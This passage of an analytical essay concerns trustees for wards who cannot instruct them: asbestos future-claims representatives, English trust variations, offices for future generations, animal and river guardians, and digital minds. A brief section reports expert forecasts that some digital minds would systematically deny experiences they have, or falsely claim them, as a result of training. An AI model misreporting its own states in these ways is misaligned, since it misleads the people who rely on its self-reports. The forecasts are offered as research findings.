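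Tung also thinks the representative has the least credible threat of anyone in the talks. If the talks collapse and the company breaks up, present claimants can share what is left, while people who fall ill ten years later will have nobody to sue. This resembles the bargain in which C loses 20 units if talks break down and gains only 3.3 from a consent right.

When Tung was writing, the US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, usually suggested a candidate. Companies have since taken a bigger part. In 2018, Imerys Talc America, which over 14,000 people had sued, hired the lawyer James Patton to negotiate for future claimants. It filed for bankruptcy in early 2019 and asked the court to appoint him. His contract said he owed loyalty only to the future claimants, although Imerys paid his fees. Patton was also representing future claimants at six trusts. Even an honest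 representative has a reason not to be too difficult if they depend on companies for their next nomination.

Brown objects to the power of the claimants' lawyers. A plan needs 75 per cent of the votes, and a few law firms control such large blocks of them that they can in effect veto any asbestos bankruptcy. Companies and courts defer to these firms, and Brown writes of the "perversion" of the requirement to appoint a representative. If the company needs the firms' votes and the firms want quick payment, neither is likely to want a representative who holds up the deal. According to Midpage's summary of *In re Fairbanks Co* (2019), the bankrupt company nominated Patton with the support of the present claimants' committee. The US Trustee objected and proposed three other people.

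One law firm shifted the vote on Johnson & Johnson's plan to settle claims over its talc products. The plan offered about $9 billion through a new subsidiary, Red River Talc. At first only 70 per cent of the votes were in favour, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute, but this rose to 83 per cent when the firm changed the votes of its 11,000 clients. The judge later found that at least half of the more than 90,000 votes could not count, and rejected the plan.

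The company chose Randi Ellis, who had worked on its earlier talc cases, as the representative. ElevenFlo, a site that tracks bankruptcies, reports that she had received about $639,000 before the filing. After the judge rejected the plan, Ellis asked him to reconsider, arguing that later claimants would find it harder to recover anything without it. He refused, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Future Claims Rep for J&J Loses Bid to Revive Bankruptcy Plan* (2025). Ellis may well have been right that a trust with money in it was better for someone who falls ill in 2045 than the chance to start a lawsuit then, though a critic would say she was defending the company that had paid her.

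Some of the critics have money at stake. Brown and Tung are academics, but the objectors in court are often insurers, who help to fund the trusts. Like future claimants, insurers want strict checks on claims, but they also want the fund to be small. Six insurers challenged Patton's appointment in the Imerys case, and Krause thought most of them were simply trying to delay the plan. When Cyprus Mines, another talc company, went bankrupt, insurers put forward two of the three candidates for representative, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. But the US Trustee, which has no money at stake, argued in both Imerys and Fairbanks that judges should look beyond the company's nominee.

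Practitioners can reply that experience matters and few people have it. Krause agrees, and warns that disqualifying everyone whose firm has a connection with the industry would exclude the most effective representatives. There is also a case for letting companies hire a representative before they file, because much of the negotiation takes place then, and someone who arrives after the company and the claimants' lawyers have made their deal can only object to it.

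### What the courts now ask for

The Supreme Court dealt with the conflict between the two groups in two class actions. In *Amchem* (1997), asbestos companies had reached a settlement with one enormous class that included both sick people and people who had only been exposed. The sick wanted generous payments at once, while the exposed needed a fund that would keep its value, but the settlement did not adjust payments for inflation. The Court rejected the settlement. In a passage Tung quotes, it added that exposed people might lack the "information or foresight" to decide whether to stay in the class, so notifying them was no substitute for representing them.

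*Ortiz* (1999) applied the same reasoning to a settlement that treated the money as a limited fund. The Court held that a class with both present and future claimants must be split into parts with separate representation. The lawyers who negotiated for the class had also settled about 45,000 current cases, on terms that gave them a stake in the larger deal going through.

In *Combustion Engineering* (2004), the Third Circuit reviewed the bankruptcy plan of a company that had set up a separate trust for favoured claimants shortly before going bankrupt. The trust paid them most of what they were owed but left each with a small unpaid remainder, called a stub claim, which let them vote on the plan for everyone else. The court set aside the plan, mainly on other grounds, and told the lower courts to reconsider whether such votes and unequal payments were acceptable.

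These rulings left open what sort of person the representative should be. Several courts, including in *Duro Dyne* (2019), required only that the person be "disinterested", which rules out creditors, shareholders, recent officers of the company and people with a conflicting interest. In the Imerys case, Krause rejected this test as too weak. She reasoned that it suits accountants and other professionals who have to be neutral, but the representative's job is to take a side. The Third Circuit now requires representatives to be independent of the company and the other parties, loyal only to future claimants, and able to advocate for them effectively.

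Patton passed even though his law firm had acted for two of the insurers in another asbestos dispute. He had not worked on it, the firm had separated him from those who did, and the two insurers had signed a waiver. The ruling also let judges choose how to select a representative, so a company can still hire its candidate first and seek approval afterwards.

In October 2024 a court appointed the representative for future claimants whom the talc supplier Presperse had proposed. There was no other candidate and nobody objected, according to Mealey's report *Talc Supplier Presperse Gets Approval For Future Asbestos Claimants’ Representative* (2024). In May 2025 the judge in the Imerys case refused to let Patton also represent future claimants against the company's Italian affiliate, because she regarded the two companies as distinct and he already represented future claimants against the American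 one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Imerys Italy Unit’s Future Rep Denied by Bankruptcy Judge* (2025).

A poor choice of representative is also hard to appeal. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that insurers had no standing to challenge the representative in the bankruptcy of Hopeman Brothers, a ship contractor, according to Mealey's report *No Standing For Insurers To Challenge FCR In Hopeman Chapter 11 Case* (2026). The court confirmed Hopeman's plan that August, and ElevenFlo lists two insurers as having appealed. Krause had turned away four of the six insurers in the Imerys case, also for lack of standing. Present claimants are unlikely to complain that the representative is too weak, and future claimants do not know that they have one. That leaves the US Trustee and the judge who made the appointment to question the choice.

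### When an English court consents for the unborn

English judges can themselves consent to changes in a trust on behalf of people not yet born. Wealthy families often put property in a trust for several generations, and the adults may later want to change its terms, usually to save tax. They need the agreement of everyone with an interest in the property, including unborn grandchildren. In 1954 the House of Lords held that judges had no general power to agree for such people, but Parliament gave them one in the Variation of Trusts Act 1958. A court may consent for an unborn person only if the change would benefit that person.

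This condition protects the unborn against loss but does not entitle them to any particular share of the gain. Suppose the interest of the unborn grandchildren is worth £200,000, and a new arrangement would save the family £300,000 in tax. If the adults kept £290,000 of the saving and raised the grandchildren's interest to £210,000, the arrangement would meet the condition. A judge can ask for more. In *Re Van Gruisen's Will Trusts* (1964), the judge said that a court should take a practical view of the whole arrangement, including each side's advantages and bargaining strength. But the Act does not say how large the benefit must be.

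Judges do not insist on certainty that changing a trust will benefit an unborn child. In *Re Holt's Settlement* (1968), the change would have left a child worse off if the child had been born soon afterwards and the mother had then died early. The judge approved it anyway because he thought a sensible adult would have taken the risk.

The court can accept or refuse a deal on the unborn person's behalf, and its mandate lets it accept any deal that leaves that person even slightly better off. This protects the grandchildren well because they start with £200,000. C starts with nothing in the settlement between A and B, so a single unit would count as a benefit. The American requirement to pay present and future claims in the same manner would help C much more, since it sets C's share by comparison with what others get.

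### Something to sell

Asbestos companies need future claimants to be represented because courts will not hold people to a settlement made without anyone representing them. Those people could still sue when they fall ill, and the prospect of their lawsuits hurts a company long before anyone files them. Tung describes how lenders become reluctant, and customers and suppliers leave. The representative has bargaining power because they can help to remove this threat.

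Future claimants have fared badly when the other parties did not need to settle with them. In *Locks*, the asbestos company was closing down for good. A lawyer applied to represent future claimants, but the company and its creditors opposed him and the court refused. Future claimants got nothing, though their illnesses would be as real as those in any other case. In the more recent bankruptcy of Ben Nye, according to the law firm Goldberg Segalla, the court saw no possibility of a workable section 524(g) trust and overruled a group that objected on behalf of people who might fall ill later.

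Piper Aircraft, which faced claims from future plane crashes instead of asbestos, shows how quickly this leverage can disappear. A prospective buyer wanted protection from those claims, so the court appointed a representative. The company and its creditors later decided they could find a buyer without settling future claims, but by then they could not remove him, and the plan had to provide for his clients. Tung calls those clients lucky. If the company had changed its mind a little earlier, they would probably have had no representative.

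The bypass cost limits this leverage, as it did for C. If a buyer would pay 90 for a company free of future claims and 60 for one exposed to them, the representative can expect at most 30 from bargaining power alone, and nothing if buyers stop caring about the exposure. The representative can get more only if a judge insists on equal treatment.

Few wards have this kind of leverage. Lenders take future asbestos claims seriously because they expect courts to enforce them before a loan is repaid. A lender to bloc A today won't charge more interest because people born three centuries from now might dispute its title to an asteroid. Animals can bring claims only through humans. Today's children are much more like the asbestos claimants, and so are digital minds if A and B expect courts to recognise such minds' claims within a few decades. A trustee for either group could offer the blocs roughly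 what Patton offered Imerys, which was help in reaching a settlement that later courts would uphold.

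## How much weight have official guardians for future generations, animals and nature had?

Asbestos companies negotiate with a future claims representative because they want protection from later lawsuits. Public offices that speak for future people, animals or rivers rarely have anything comparable to offer. Their influence depends on the powers a legislature gives them and on whether others are willing to listen. It is easy to look up their legal powers, but much harder to tell what would have happened if the offices had not existed.

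### Israel: a delay before the budget

In 2001 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, created a Commissioner for Future Generations. One member, Tommy Lapid, proposed the post, and no public campaign preceded it. Lapid's original bill would have required ministers to consult the commissioner before issuing many kinds of regulation. The governing coalition would accept only an adviser inside parliament, according to Shoham and Lamay (2006) in the *Handbook of Intergenerational Justice*. Shlomo Shoham, a former judge, was the only person to hold the post, and he had at most four staff.

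Shoham could speak in committee and demand documents from ministries and state companies. He could also ask for as much time as he thought he needed to prepare an opinion on a bill. *Democratic Governance for the Future* (Rose and Hoffmann 2026) describes this power as equivalent to a suspensive veto, which delays a decision without stopping it for good. A delay could do serious damage at budget time, because the Knesset had to dissolve and face elections if it did not pass the budget by March.

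Shoham's clearest success depended on the deadline for the 2003 budget. To save money, the government wanted to postpone a law that would bring children with special needs into ordinary schools. Shoham argued in committee that the delay would save less than 1 per cent of the budget and cost society far more later. With the budget vote only days away, he also let officials know that he might ask for more time, and the government gave in.

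Shoham never had to carry out the threat, which is how threat power should work in theory. But this is his own account, and he was also arguing his case openly, so the officials may have had other reasons to yield. The beneficiaries were also living children, many with parents who could vote.

Shoham seldom used this power. A simple majority could change the law behind his office, and members had already introduced one bill to cut his authority and another to abolish the post. It was safer for him to use publicity. After a state-owned chemical plant closed in 2004, it emerged that most of its workers were ill with related diseases. Shoham demanded their medical files and the plant's safety rules, then passed information to the press. A public campaign and eventually legal action followed.

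Rose and Hoffmann count 166 legislative initiatives by the commissioner and his staff, of which 93 (56 per cent) succeeded. But nobody knows how many of the 93 would have succeeded anyway, and a commissioner worried about his office's survival would tend to choose causes that could win. When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset left the post empty, and it formally abolished the office in 2010.

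### Hungary: the power to suspend and to sue

Hungary's office had stronger powers and resulted from a long campaign by the environmental group Protect the Future. László Sólyom, a former member of the group, became president in 2005, and in 2007 parliament voted almost unanimously to create an Ombudsman for Future Generations. Sándor Fülöp took up the post in 2008 with about 35 staff, most of them lawyers.

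Fülöp could investigate complaints and enter a site where irreversible damage was imminent. He could also suspend environmentally harmful administrative measures until their legality was reviewed, and ask the Constitutional Court to review a law. Recipients of his recommendations had to answer within 30 days.

In its first 18 months the office handled 422 complaints and opened 271 investigations. Rose and Hoffmann credit it with stopping a change to the development plan for Budapest's 15th district, which would have increased pollution and covered more land with buildings and paving. The office also made a factory meet noise limits. These cases are somewhat better evidence than the Israeli totals, because each involved a particular decision that Fülöp had the legal means to change. However, an office that works largely from complaints will tend to deal with harms that living people have noticed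 and have their own reasons to oppose, such as pollution in the 15th district.

Fülöp also sought publicity, and 353 press articles covered his work in those 18 months. None of this protected the office after Viktor Orbán's coalition won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010. The new majority rewrote the constitution and, from 2012, made the ombudsman a deputy to a general Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. The deputy has almost the same formal duties but can carry them out only with the commissioner's agreement. Fülöp resigned in September 2012.

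### Wales: a duty to give reasons

The Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 requires most public bodies in Wales to set long-term objectives and take reasonable steps to meet them. A commissioner advises the bodies, monitors them and makes recommendations. A body may reject a recommendation, but it must publish its reasons. The commissioner cannot delay a decision or take anyone to court for breaking the Act.

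People who think the office has real influence usually point to the M4 relief road. The Welsh government planned about 14 miles of motorway around Newport, across the Gwent Levels wetlands. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, publicly opposed the plan and told the planning inquiry that it conflicted with the Act. The government's lawyers disagreed, and the inspector recommended building the road. But in June 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road.

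Drakeford refused mainly because the road would have cost well over £1 billion, but he said he would have refused on environmental grounds even if the money had been available. Howe may have strengthened the environmental argument, but conservation groups had been making it for years. Drakeford had also recently replaced Carwyn Jones, who had favoured the road, and Howe could not have stopped Jones from approving it if he had stayed. The case shows that a commissioner can help a sympathetic minister, but gives little reason to think she could block a decision she opposed.

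Recent reviews found a similarly modest effect across the public sector. In 2025 the Auditor General for Wales, quoted by Rose and Hoffmann, found that the Act was influencing long-term planning and everyday decisions but was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Some public bodies had given the Act little or no explicit thought.

The Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh Parliament, reached much the same view in March 2026. Its report, *Fit for the Future?*, describes mixed results and low public awareness, and notes complaints about the Act's "lack of teeth". It recommends that the next government consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges. The committee thought the commissioner's formal reviews were an effective way to hold public bodies to account, but found that accounting rules stopped the office from saving up money to pay for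 reviews. At one of the committee's hearings, Mick Antoniw, a Labour member who had scrutinised the original bill, warned that the Act could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise", the Caerphilly Observer reported.

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) gives more favourable figures. All 13 of the boards that coordinate local public services are now working on climate risk assessments, compared with half before the commissioner's latest five-yearly report. The timing suggests that the report helped, though the boards may have had other reasons. It is also easier to get public bodies to assess risks than to spend money on reducing them. The Senedd committee wanted public bodies to put much more into preventing future problems, and noted that the government had rejected the Auditor General's recommendation on this.

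### The UN and the EU

Wales has also had some influence abroad. Rose and Hoffmann say the commissioner's team helped shape the United Nations Declaration on Future Generations, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. Howe then advised on a handbook for governments that want to implement it, published by the School of International Futures (SOIF, 2024). The declaration is not binding. In it, governments took note of a proposal for a UN envoy for future generations and agreed to review progress at a later session of the Assembly.

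The European Union has had a commissioner responsible for intergenerational fairness since late 2024. The Good Lobby (2026), a group that promotes civic advocacy, describes the subject as rising on the EU's agenda. The commissioner is a member of the EU's executive, like those responsible for trade and farming, and not an independent trustee. The commissioner could influence proposals while officials are still drafting them, which the Hungarian and Israeli offices often found difficult, but has no special right to delay or refuse a proposal.

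### Zurich's lawyer for animals

Few public offices have acted for animals. The Swiss canton of Zurich created one in the early 1990s because people accused of cruelty had lawyers who could question the evidence and appeal, while the animals had only a prosecutor with many other cases. Zurich's animal lawyer could read the files, take part in the proceedings and appeal against lenient decisions.

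Antoine Goetschel, Zurich's animal lawyer from 2007 to 2010, became widely known for acting on behalf of a pike. He argued that an angler had made the fish suffer unlawfully by taking about ten minutes to land it. The court acquitted the angler. Soon after the verdict, in March 2010, about 70 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to require an animal lawyer in every canton. Zurich closed its own office at the end of that year and gave the animal lawyer's role in court to the cantonal veterinary office.

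Supporters of the office argued that cantons without an animal lawyer prosecuted far fewer cases. The office may explain part of that difference, but a canton that appoints an animal lawyer probably takes cruelty more seriously to begin with. The lawyer's role was also narrow. Goetschel could ask a court to enforce the law against someone who kept pigs illegally, but he had no say in how closely the law allowed farmers to confine pigs.

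Other proposals would give animals representation in lawmaking. Vink (2019), in *The open society and its animals*, considers reserved seats in parliament for animals' representatives and a commission on animal welfare, possibly with a veto. Reserved seats would matter only in close votes, just as a trustee's single vote matters only when A and B disagree. A veto could block any majority, but it raises two of the problems Vink lists: how much power to give the representatives and how to stop them from abusing it.

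Vink does not expect political reforms alone to meet all the needs of animals, and also considers legal reforms, such as fundamental rights or a constitutional commitment to animal welfare. A farmer could then lose in court even with parliament's support, but someone would still have to bring the case.

### Guardians who can sue for a river

In *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), the American lawyer Christopher Stone proposed giving legal rights to natural objects such as forests and rivers. Courts already let guardians act for people who cannot manage their own affairs, and companies go to court through human representatives. Stone thought someone who cared about a threatened river could similarly ask a court to appoint a guardian for it.

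Stone argued that a river's guardian should be able to sue even if no human had suffered harm. The court should count the damage to the river itself as well as the losses of people downstream, and any compensation should go towards restoring the river. Without these changes, a polluter could compensate the farmers downstream and carry on polluting.

Stone wrote the article with a particular case in mind, in which the Sierra Club, an American conservation group, was trying to stop Disney from building a ski resort in Mineral King, a valley in California. The Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that the club had not shown any injury to its members. Justice William Douglas cited Stone in a dissent that argued the valley should be able to sue in its own name. The club then amended its claim to include members who visited the valley, and the case went on. Disney never built the resort, and Congress added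 the valley to a national park in 1978. The valley survived because its hikers had standing to sue and politicians took their side.

*Just preservation* (Treves, Santiago-Ávila and Lynn, 2019) goes further than Stone by proposing a court with constitutional powers, in which trained advocates would argue for non-human beings and future life against people who want to use nature now. Such a court could give wards more than a hearing, but only if a legislature created it and governments obeyed it.

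New Zealand has come closest to Stone's idea. A 2017 Act made the Whanganui River a legal person with two guardians, one nominated by the Crown and the other by the Māori tribes with interests in the river. Officials who make certain decisions about the river must take account of its legal status and a set of agreed values. The Act also transferred the parts of the riverbed that the Crown owned to the river.

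The Whanganui River's protection came out of a legal settlement. The Whanganui tribes had pursued claims to the river since the nineteenth century, and in 1999 the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates breaches of the 1840 treaty between the Crown and Māori, found largely in their favour. The government wanted a final settlement, and only the claimants could agree to one, so they had something close to a consent right. They used it to win protection for the river as well as money for themselves. A well-known Whanganui saying, which means "I am the river, and the river is me", reflects their view that the river and its people could hardly be separated.

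The settlement left existing private property rights in place and did not give the river ownership of its water. A power company could keep diverting water from the upper river under its existing permits. The guardians have a much stronger position than an ordinary adviser, but living people with claims of their own won that position for them, and the Crown kept some of the most valuable things out of the settlement.

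### Formal power, publicity or allies?

*Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?* (Rose 2024) scores eight offices for future generations on 21 features, such as the power to propose laws and access to the courts. The scores measure formal power rather than results. The table lists three of them beside the effects described above.

| Body | Strongest power | Score (of 21) | Clearest effect | What became of it |
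|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian ombudsman | Suspending measures, going to court | 19 | Stopped a development plan in Budapest | Became a deputy post in 2012 |
| Israeli commissioner | Delaying bills | 15 | Law on children with special needs | Vacant from 2006, ended in 2010 |
| Welsh commissioner | Requiring public reasons | 12 | Changes in planning, perhaps the M4 decision | Still active |
| Zurich animal lawyer | Taking part in prosecutions | Not scored | Probably more prosecutions | Closed in 2010 |
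| Whanganui guardians | Acting for the river as a legal person | Not scored | A duty on officials to consider the river | Still active |

Formal powers seem to have helped guardians influence individual decisions. The offices that most plausibly changed an outcome by themselves were in Hungary and Israel, where they could impose delays or go to court. By contrast, a French council for future generations had only two weak powers. Its president, the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau, resigned in 1995 over the government's decision to resume nuclear tests, and the tests went ahead. In 2015 all the members of Malta's Guardian of Future Generations, set up three years earlier, resigned because they had too little money to do the job.

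But the scores can be misleading. Hungary's deputy commissioner scores 13, one point more than the Welsh commissioner, even though the deputy needs a superior's agreement to act.

In a different comparison, von Knebel rated nine institutions from 0 to 5 in 2023 and gave Wales 4.1 and Israel 1.5, as Kopča (2024) reports in *The Success and Failure of Institutions for Future Generations*. Each rating is an average over seven qualities, including longevity and public reception, so an office that angers politicians and loses its funding will score badly even if it has changed important laws. Von Knebel also acknowledged that the method could not identify specific changes the institutions had achieved.

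Publicity gives a trustee power only if the people it reaches care about the ward and can put pressure on those in charge. It helped Shoham in the chemical plant case, where the victims were sick workers whom the public could easily pity. It helped Goetschel less, since his most famous client was a fish of a kind that many people eat.

Allies therefore explain more of these offices' record than publicity does. Parents stood to gain from Israel's schools law, residents from the decision in Budapest, conservationists from the outcome at Newport, and Māori claimants from the outcome on the Whanganui. No office in these cases won anything substantial for wards whom no organised group of living people wanted to help. This may be because offices choose cases in which they have allies, but a trustee for people born three centuries from now would often have no such cases to choose.

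The stakes were also small compared with those in a division of 100 units. The Israeli government gave up a saving of less than 1 per cent of its budget. This record gives no evidence that an office with similar powers could persuade blocs A and B to hand over a third of what they hoped to get.

### Should an unelected guardian be able to block living voters?

Suppose a government wins an election by promising to build a reservoir, and an appointed guardian vetoes it on behalf of people not yet born. Voters cannot dismiss the guardian, and nobody can ask the unborn whether they agree with the veto. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes a member of the Knesset who felt that even Israel's much weaker commission had gone beyond supplying facts and was "determining morally what is good and what is bad".

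One reply is that real offices have had no such veto. Shoham could slow parliament down and the Welsh commissioner can demand reasons, but elected politicians still make the final decision. This reply defends those offices only on the grounds that they are weak, so it does not help anyone who wants to give a trustee a true consent right.

Democracies do restrict majorities in other ways. González-Ricoy, in *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*, distinguishes devices that move authority to independent bodies from devices that bind politicians to rules they can't break without consequences. Central banks are an example of the first, and limits on public debt are an example of the second. Both are imperfect precedents for guardians, because voters can judge a central bank by the prices they pay, whereas the results of a guardian's decisions may appear only after everyone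 who could have objected has died.

Defenders can also use the objection to support their own case. Rose points to a gap in democratic representation, since future generations will live with today's decisions but have no voice in them. If everyone affected by a decision should have a say, a vote among the living leaves out most of those people. That is a good argument for giving future people some representation, but not for any particular amount. If each of them counted as one voter, they would outvote the living on everything.

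A narrower mandate would avoid that result. Shoham thought his job was to keep as many choices as possible open for future people, so he concentrated on decisions that would severely restrict those choices. On this view, a guardian could oppose draining an aquifer that would take thousands of years to refill, but should not block a change in income tax, which the next parliament can reverse. This would protect later voters' power to decide for themselves.

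Living voters might also agree to a strong guardian. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Survey on Potential Institutions for Future Generations* (2024) covered six countries, including Sweden and Nigeria, and found that popular options included expert councils and a power to sue governments that neglect future generations. Support in a survey may not carry over to a vote, though, and the Swiss voted heavily against creating animal lawyers.

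The objection is weaker against a trustee in the talks between A and B than against one in an ordinary parliament. The voters of the two blocs may be a minority of the people alive, and they would be dividing resources that nobody yet owns. A later majority can repeal a mistaken ordinary law, but no later majority, even of the blocs' own descendants, could undo a permanent division of those resources.

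## Can a trustee know and serve the interests of those who cannot instruct them?

A trustee who could block a permanent division of the future would have to decide on what grounds to do so. C's members cannot give instructions or complain if the trustee betrays them, and some of them will exist only if the settlement goes a particular way.

### Three trustees for one forest

Suppose blocs A and B plan to clear a forest full of frogs. A pair of frogs may produce thousands of eggs in a lifetime, and if the population is stable, only about two of the offspring live long enough to breed. Most of the others starve, dry out or get eaten within weeks. One trustee might conclude that these short lives are mostly suffering, and welcome the clearance because it would prevent them. A second might insist on leaving the forest alone, arguing that people have no business deciding whether a frog's life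 is worth living. A third might want to keep the forest and improve it, perhaps with contraceptives, so that fewer tadpoles hatch and a larger share survive.

All three trustees could be honest and well informed, yet the first would sign a settlement that the second would veto, so a bloc that wanted the timber would naturally nominate the first. Research on whether tadpoles feel pain might bring the first and third closer to agreement, but it wouldn't change the second's view, which doesn't depend on the balance of pain.

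The three might all oppose a proposal by A to stock a lifeless planet with wild animals, though. The first trustee would object to the suffering and the second to the interference. The third would want to wait until somebody knew how to give the animals good lives. A trustee who is unsure which view is right can look for terms that all three views support and otherwise try to keep the decision open, since later generations can clear a forest but can't easily bring one back. But waiting isn't neutral, because on the first view every year of delay lets another year's tadpoles suffer.

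### Needs before tastes

In the 1830s the Swedish navy began planting oaks on the island of Visingsö to supply its future shipyards. The trees were ready in the 1970s, long after the navy had stopped building wooden warships. A trustee for people born three centuries from now would likewise have to guess what they will want, but could be fairly sure that they will need food, clean water and clean air.

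A trustee can waste resources by guessing wrong about what future people will want. Suppose they will want one of five things, each equally likely, and the trustee commits 20 of C's units to one of them. Four times out of five, the units go to something they don't want. If the trustee leaves the units uncommitted, future people can spend them on whichever of the five they want.

A floor of basic needs is also easier to defend in the talks. A and B may never agree on whether people in 2400 will care about wilderness, but they can hardly deny that those people will need water. Anyone can check whether a settlement leaves enough water, so the floor is suitable for a mandate.

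But the floor may be low. If C's basic needs would take 12 units and its impartial share is 33, A and B will gladly treat the 12 as C's whole claim. The trustee should also ask for the other 21, in a form that the wards can redirect later, such as energy that is still unassigned. For the frogs, even the floor is disputed, because the first two trustees disagree about whether a tadpole's needs include staying alive.

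### People who owe their lives to the settlement

Suppose A and B can either use up their most accessible resources within two centuries or make them last a thousand years. The choice will affect where people live, whom they meet and when they conceive children. A different moment of conception produces a different child, so after three centuries of the wasteful plan, probably nobody alive would have existed under the careful one. These people are poorer than those who would have lived under the careful plan, but their lives are worth living. None of them can say the careful plan would have been better for them, because they would never have been born.

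The philosopher Derek Parfit set out this puzzle, the non-identity problem, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Cormack (2019), in *Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice*, presents it as a clash between three beliefs: that an act is wrong only if it makes someone worse off, that giving someone a life worth living doesn't make them worse off, and that using up the resources is still wrong.

Parfit gave up the first belief. He thought that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. A trustee who accepts this can argue for the careful plan, but would be acting for a better future rather than for anyone in it. The principle does not cover cases where the numbers differ, as they would if B's plan created billions of digital minds and A's created none.

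Another philosopher, Rahul Kumar, thinks we have duties to future people, but he separates wronging them from harming them. A drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian wrongs them without harming them. Similarly, Kumar argues, whoever turns out to be living in 2400 can expect certain things of earlier generations. Parfit objected that "whoever turns out to be living in 2400" is a description, and that nobody can owe anything to a description. Cormack thinks this is a real difficulty for Kumar, who follows Scanlon in asking what actual people could reject, but only a small one for a contract like Rawls's, in which representatives choose rules for people whose identities they don't know.

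Kumar's idea suits a trustee well, since English judges already consent on behalf of "unborn grandchildren" without knowing who the grandchildren will be. But Cormack derives only humanitarian duties from Kumar's idea, based on rights that any future person would have, and needs a separate argument about cooperation between generations to go further. C's floor is therefore easier to defend against the non-identity problem than its claim to a third of everything.

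### Minds made to want little

Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who sign a contract with a rich man to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. If they had refused, this child would never have existed, and its life, though hard, may be worth living. Most people think the couple wrong the child anyway. A company that builds a digital mind for a life of service could offer the same excuse, but unlike the couple, it could also choose what the new mind wants.

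Parfit discusses a man, born to a teenage mother, who wrote to *The Times* to protest when a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man said that his life had been difficult but that he was glad to have it. His letter carries some weight because his mother could not have arranged for him to write it. Such a letter from a digital mind would carry less weight if its makers had designed it to be grateful, because it would write the letter however its life had gone.

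Suppose the minds that B plans to run would ordinarily have a claim to 20 units, but designing them to have very modest wants would cut the claim to 2. B could then gain up to 18 units by switching to that design. A trustee who relied only on the minds' preferences would have to accept the smaller claim.

Such design may not always be wrong. Nobody thinks a breeder wrongs a dog by failing to give it political ambitions. B's case is suspicious because B both chooses the wants and keeps the savings. A trustee could ask for a rule about makers' conduct, such as a ban on reducing a mind's wants in order to owe it less. Or the trustee could insist that any mind able to reason must also be able to reconsider its aims and refuse its work. Kumar's approach supports this second demand, since he bases what people can expect of one another on their capacity to govern their own lives.

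Other digital minds might want a great deal and never say so. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. Some pointed out that companies have strong incentives to train digital minds not to claim experiences or rights, because such claims could bring regulation or public controversy. They added that developers already use training on human feedback to steer AI systems away from claiming to be conscious.

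The experts made estimates for ten years after the creation of the first digital mind, assuming that it is a machine-learning system created by 2040. Their median estimate was that 11.5 per cent of digital minds would systematically deny having experiences that they do have. They also estimated that 14 per cent of AI systems built for conversation, again at the median, would falsely claim to have experiences.

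Most of the experts doubted that training would silence every digital mind. Their median estimate was an 88 per cent chance that at least 10,000 would persistently claim to have good or bad experiences, 80 per cent that as many would claim legal protection, and 70 per cent that as many would claim civil rights. But if there were a billion digital minds, 999,990,000 could stay silent and the forecasts could still be right. Caviola and Saad also warn that people who take digital minds seriously were probably overrepresented in the sample.

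If these forecasts are even roughly right, a trustee cannot just count complaints. The trustee would need to see how the makers trained each system, and ideally to question versions from before the makers discouraged such claims.

### Possible clients and future clients

A trustee could not serve every being that might exist, because each possible settlement would create people who would not exist under any other. If existing is a benefit to them, the trustee should favour whichever plan creates the most lives worth living, however poor those lives are. B could then claim to be generous by offering the trustee ten billion barely tolerable lives in place of one billion good ones.

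Cormack argues that only those who have existed, exist now or will exist can have claims. Parfit had objected that contractors who know they exist are biased, like men choosing a principle that disadvantages women. But the women exist and would suffer from the men's choice, whereas someone who never exists loses nothing. A trustee who takes this view cannot demand that anyone be created, but can demand that any being A or B creates get at least the floor. The trustee can also object to creating beings whose lives would be wretched, since those beings would exist and suffer.

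The conditional demand also has to cover how many minds are created. Suppose C gets 33 units, and every million digital minds need one unit to reach the floor. If B creates 66 million minds and leaves C's fund to support them, each gets half of what it needs. The trustee therefore needs a rule that whoever creates a ward must first set aside enough to support it. B might respond by creating fewer minds, and on this view nobody could complain about that.

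### Seats for the slaveholders

Even a trustee who knows exactly what the wards need may not want to get it for them. In 1787, the framers of the United States Constitution had to decide how to count enslaved people when dividing seats in the House of Representatives among the states. Southern states wanted to count all of them and northern states none, according to *The Impact of the Three-fifths Clause on Representation in U.S. House* (2021), by CSAC, a centre for the study of the Constitution. They compromised on three-fifths. Enslaved people could not vote, so the extra seats went to representatives chosen by the free men of the slaveholding states.

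The House had 105 seats after the 1790 census, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Apportionment Legislation 1790–1830*. The historian Patrick Rael calculates in *A Compact for the Good of America?* that the three-fifths clause gave southern states 14 more seats than if only free people had counted. CSAC estimates that counting enslaved people fully would have given those states another six. Counting enslaved people more fully gave their captors more power, so enslaved people would have been better off if they had not been counted at all.

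The delegates understood this. In a speech to the Philadelphia Convention on 8 August 1787, Gouverneur Morris asked why the enslaved did not vote if they were people, and why no other property counted if they were property. The rule rewarded states for importing more enslaved people, and Morris complained that it would give a Georgian who went to Africa and carried people off into bondage more votes than a citizen of Pennsylvania who was horrified by the practice.

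In *Not “Three-Fifths of a Person”* (Commonplace, 2024), the historian Nathaniel Green shows that southern defenders of the Constitution stressed the humanity of the enslaved because the South's extra seats under the three-fifths clause depended on it. James Madison conceded that if the law restored the rights of the enslaved, they would be due an equal share of representation. A company that ran a billion digital minds might likewise become the strongest advocate of their personhood if it could cast their votes.

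The extra seats hurt other people too. The Indian Removal Act of 1830, which cleared Native peoples from their lands in the South, passed the House by 102 votes to 97. According to We're History's *The 3/5ths Clause and Indian Removal*, members from slave states favoured it by 61 to 15. With ten fewer slave-state members, split in the same proportion, the bill would have failed by 95 to 94.

### Nauru's phosphate

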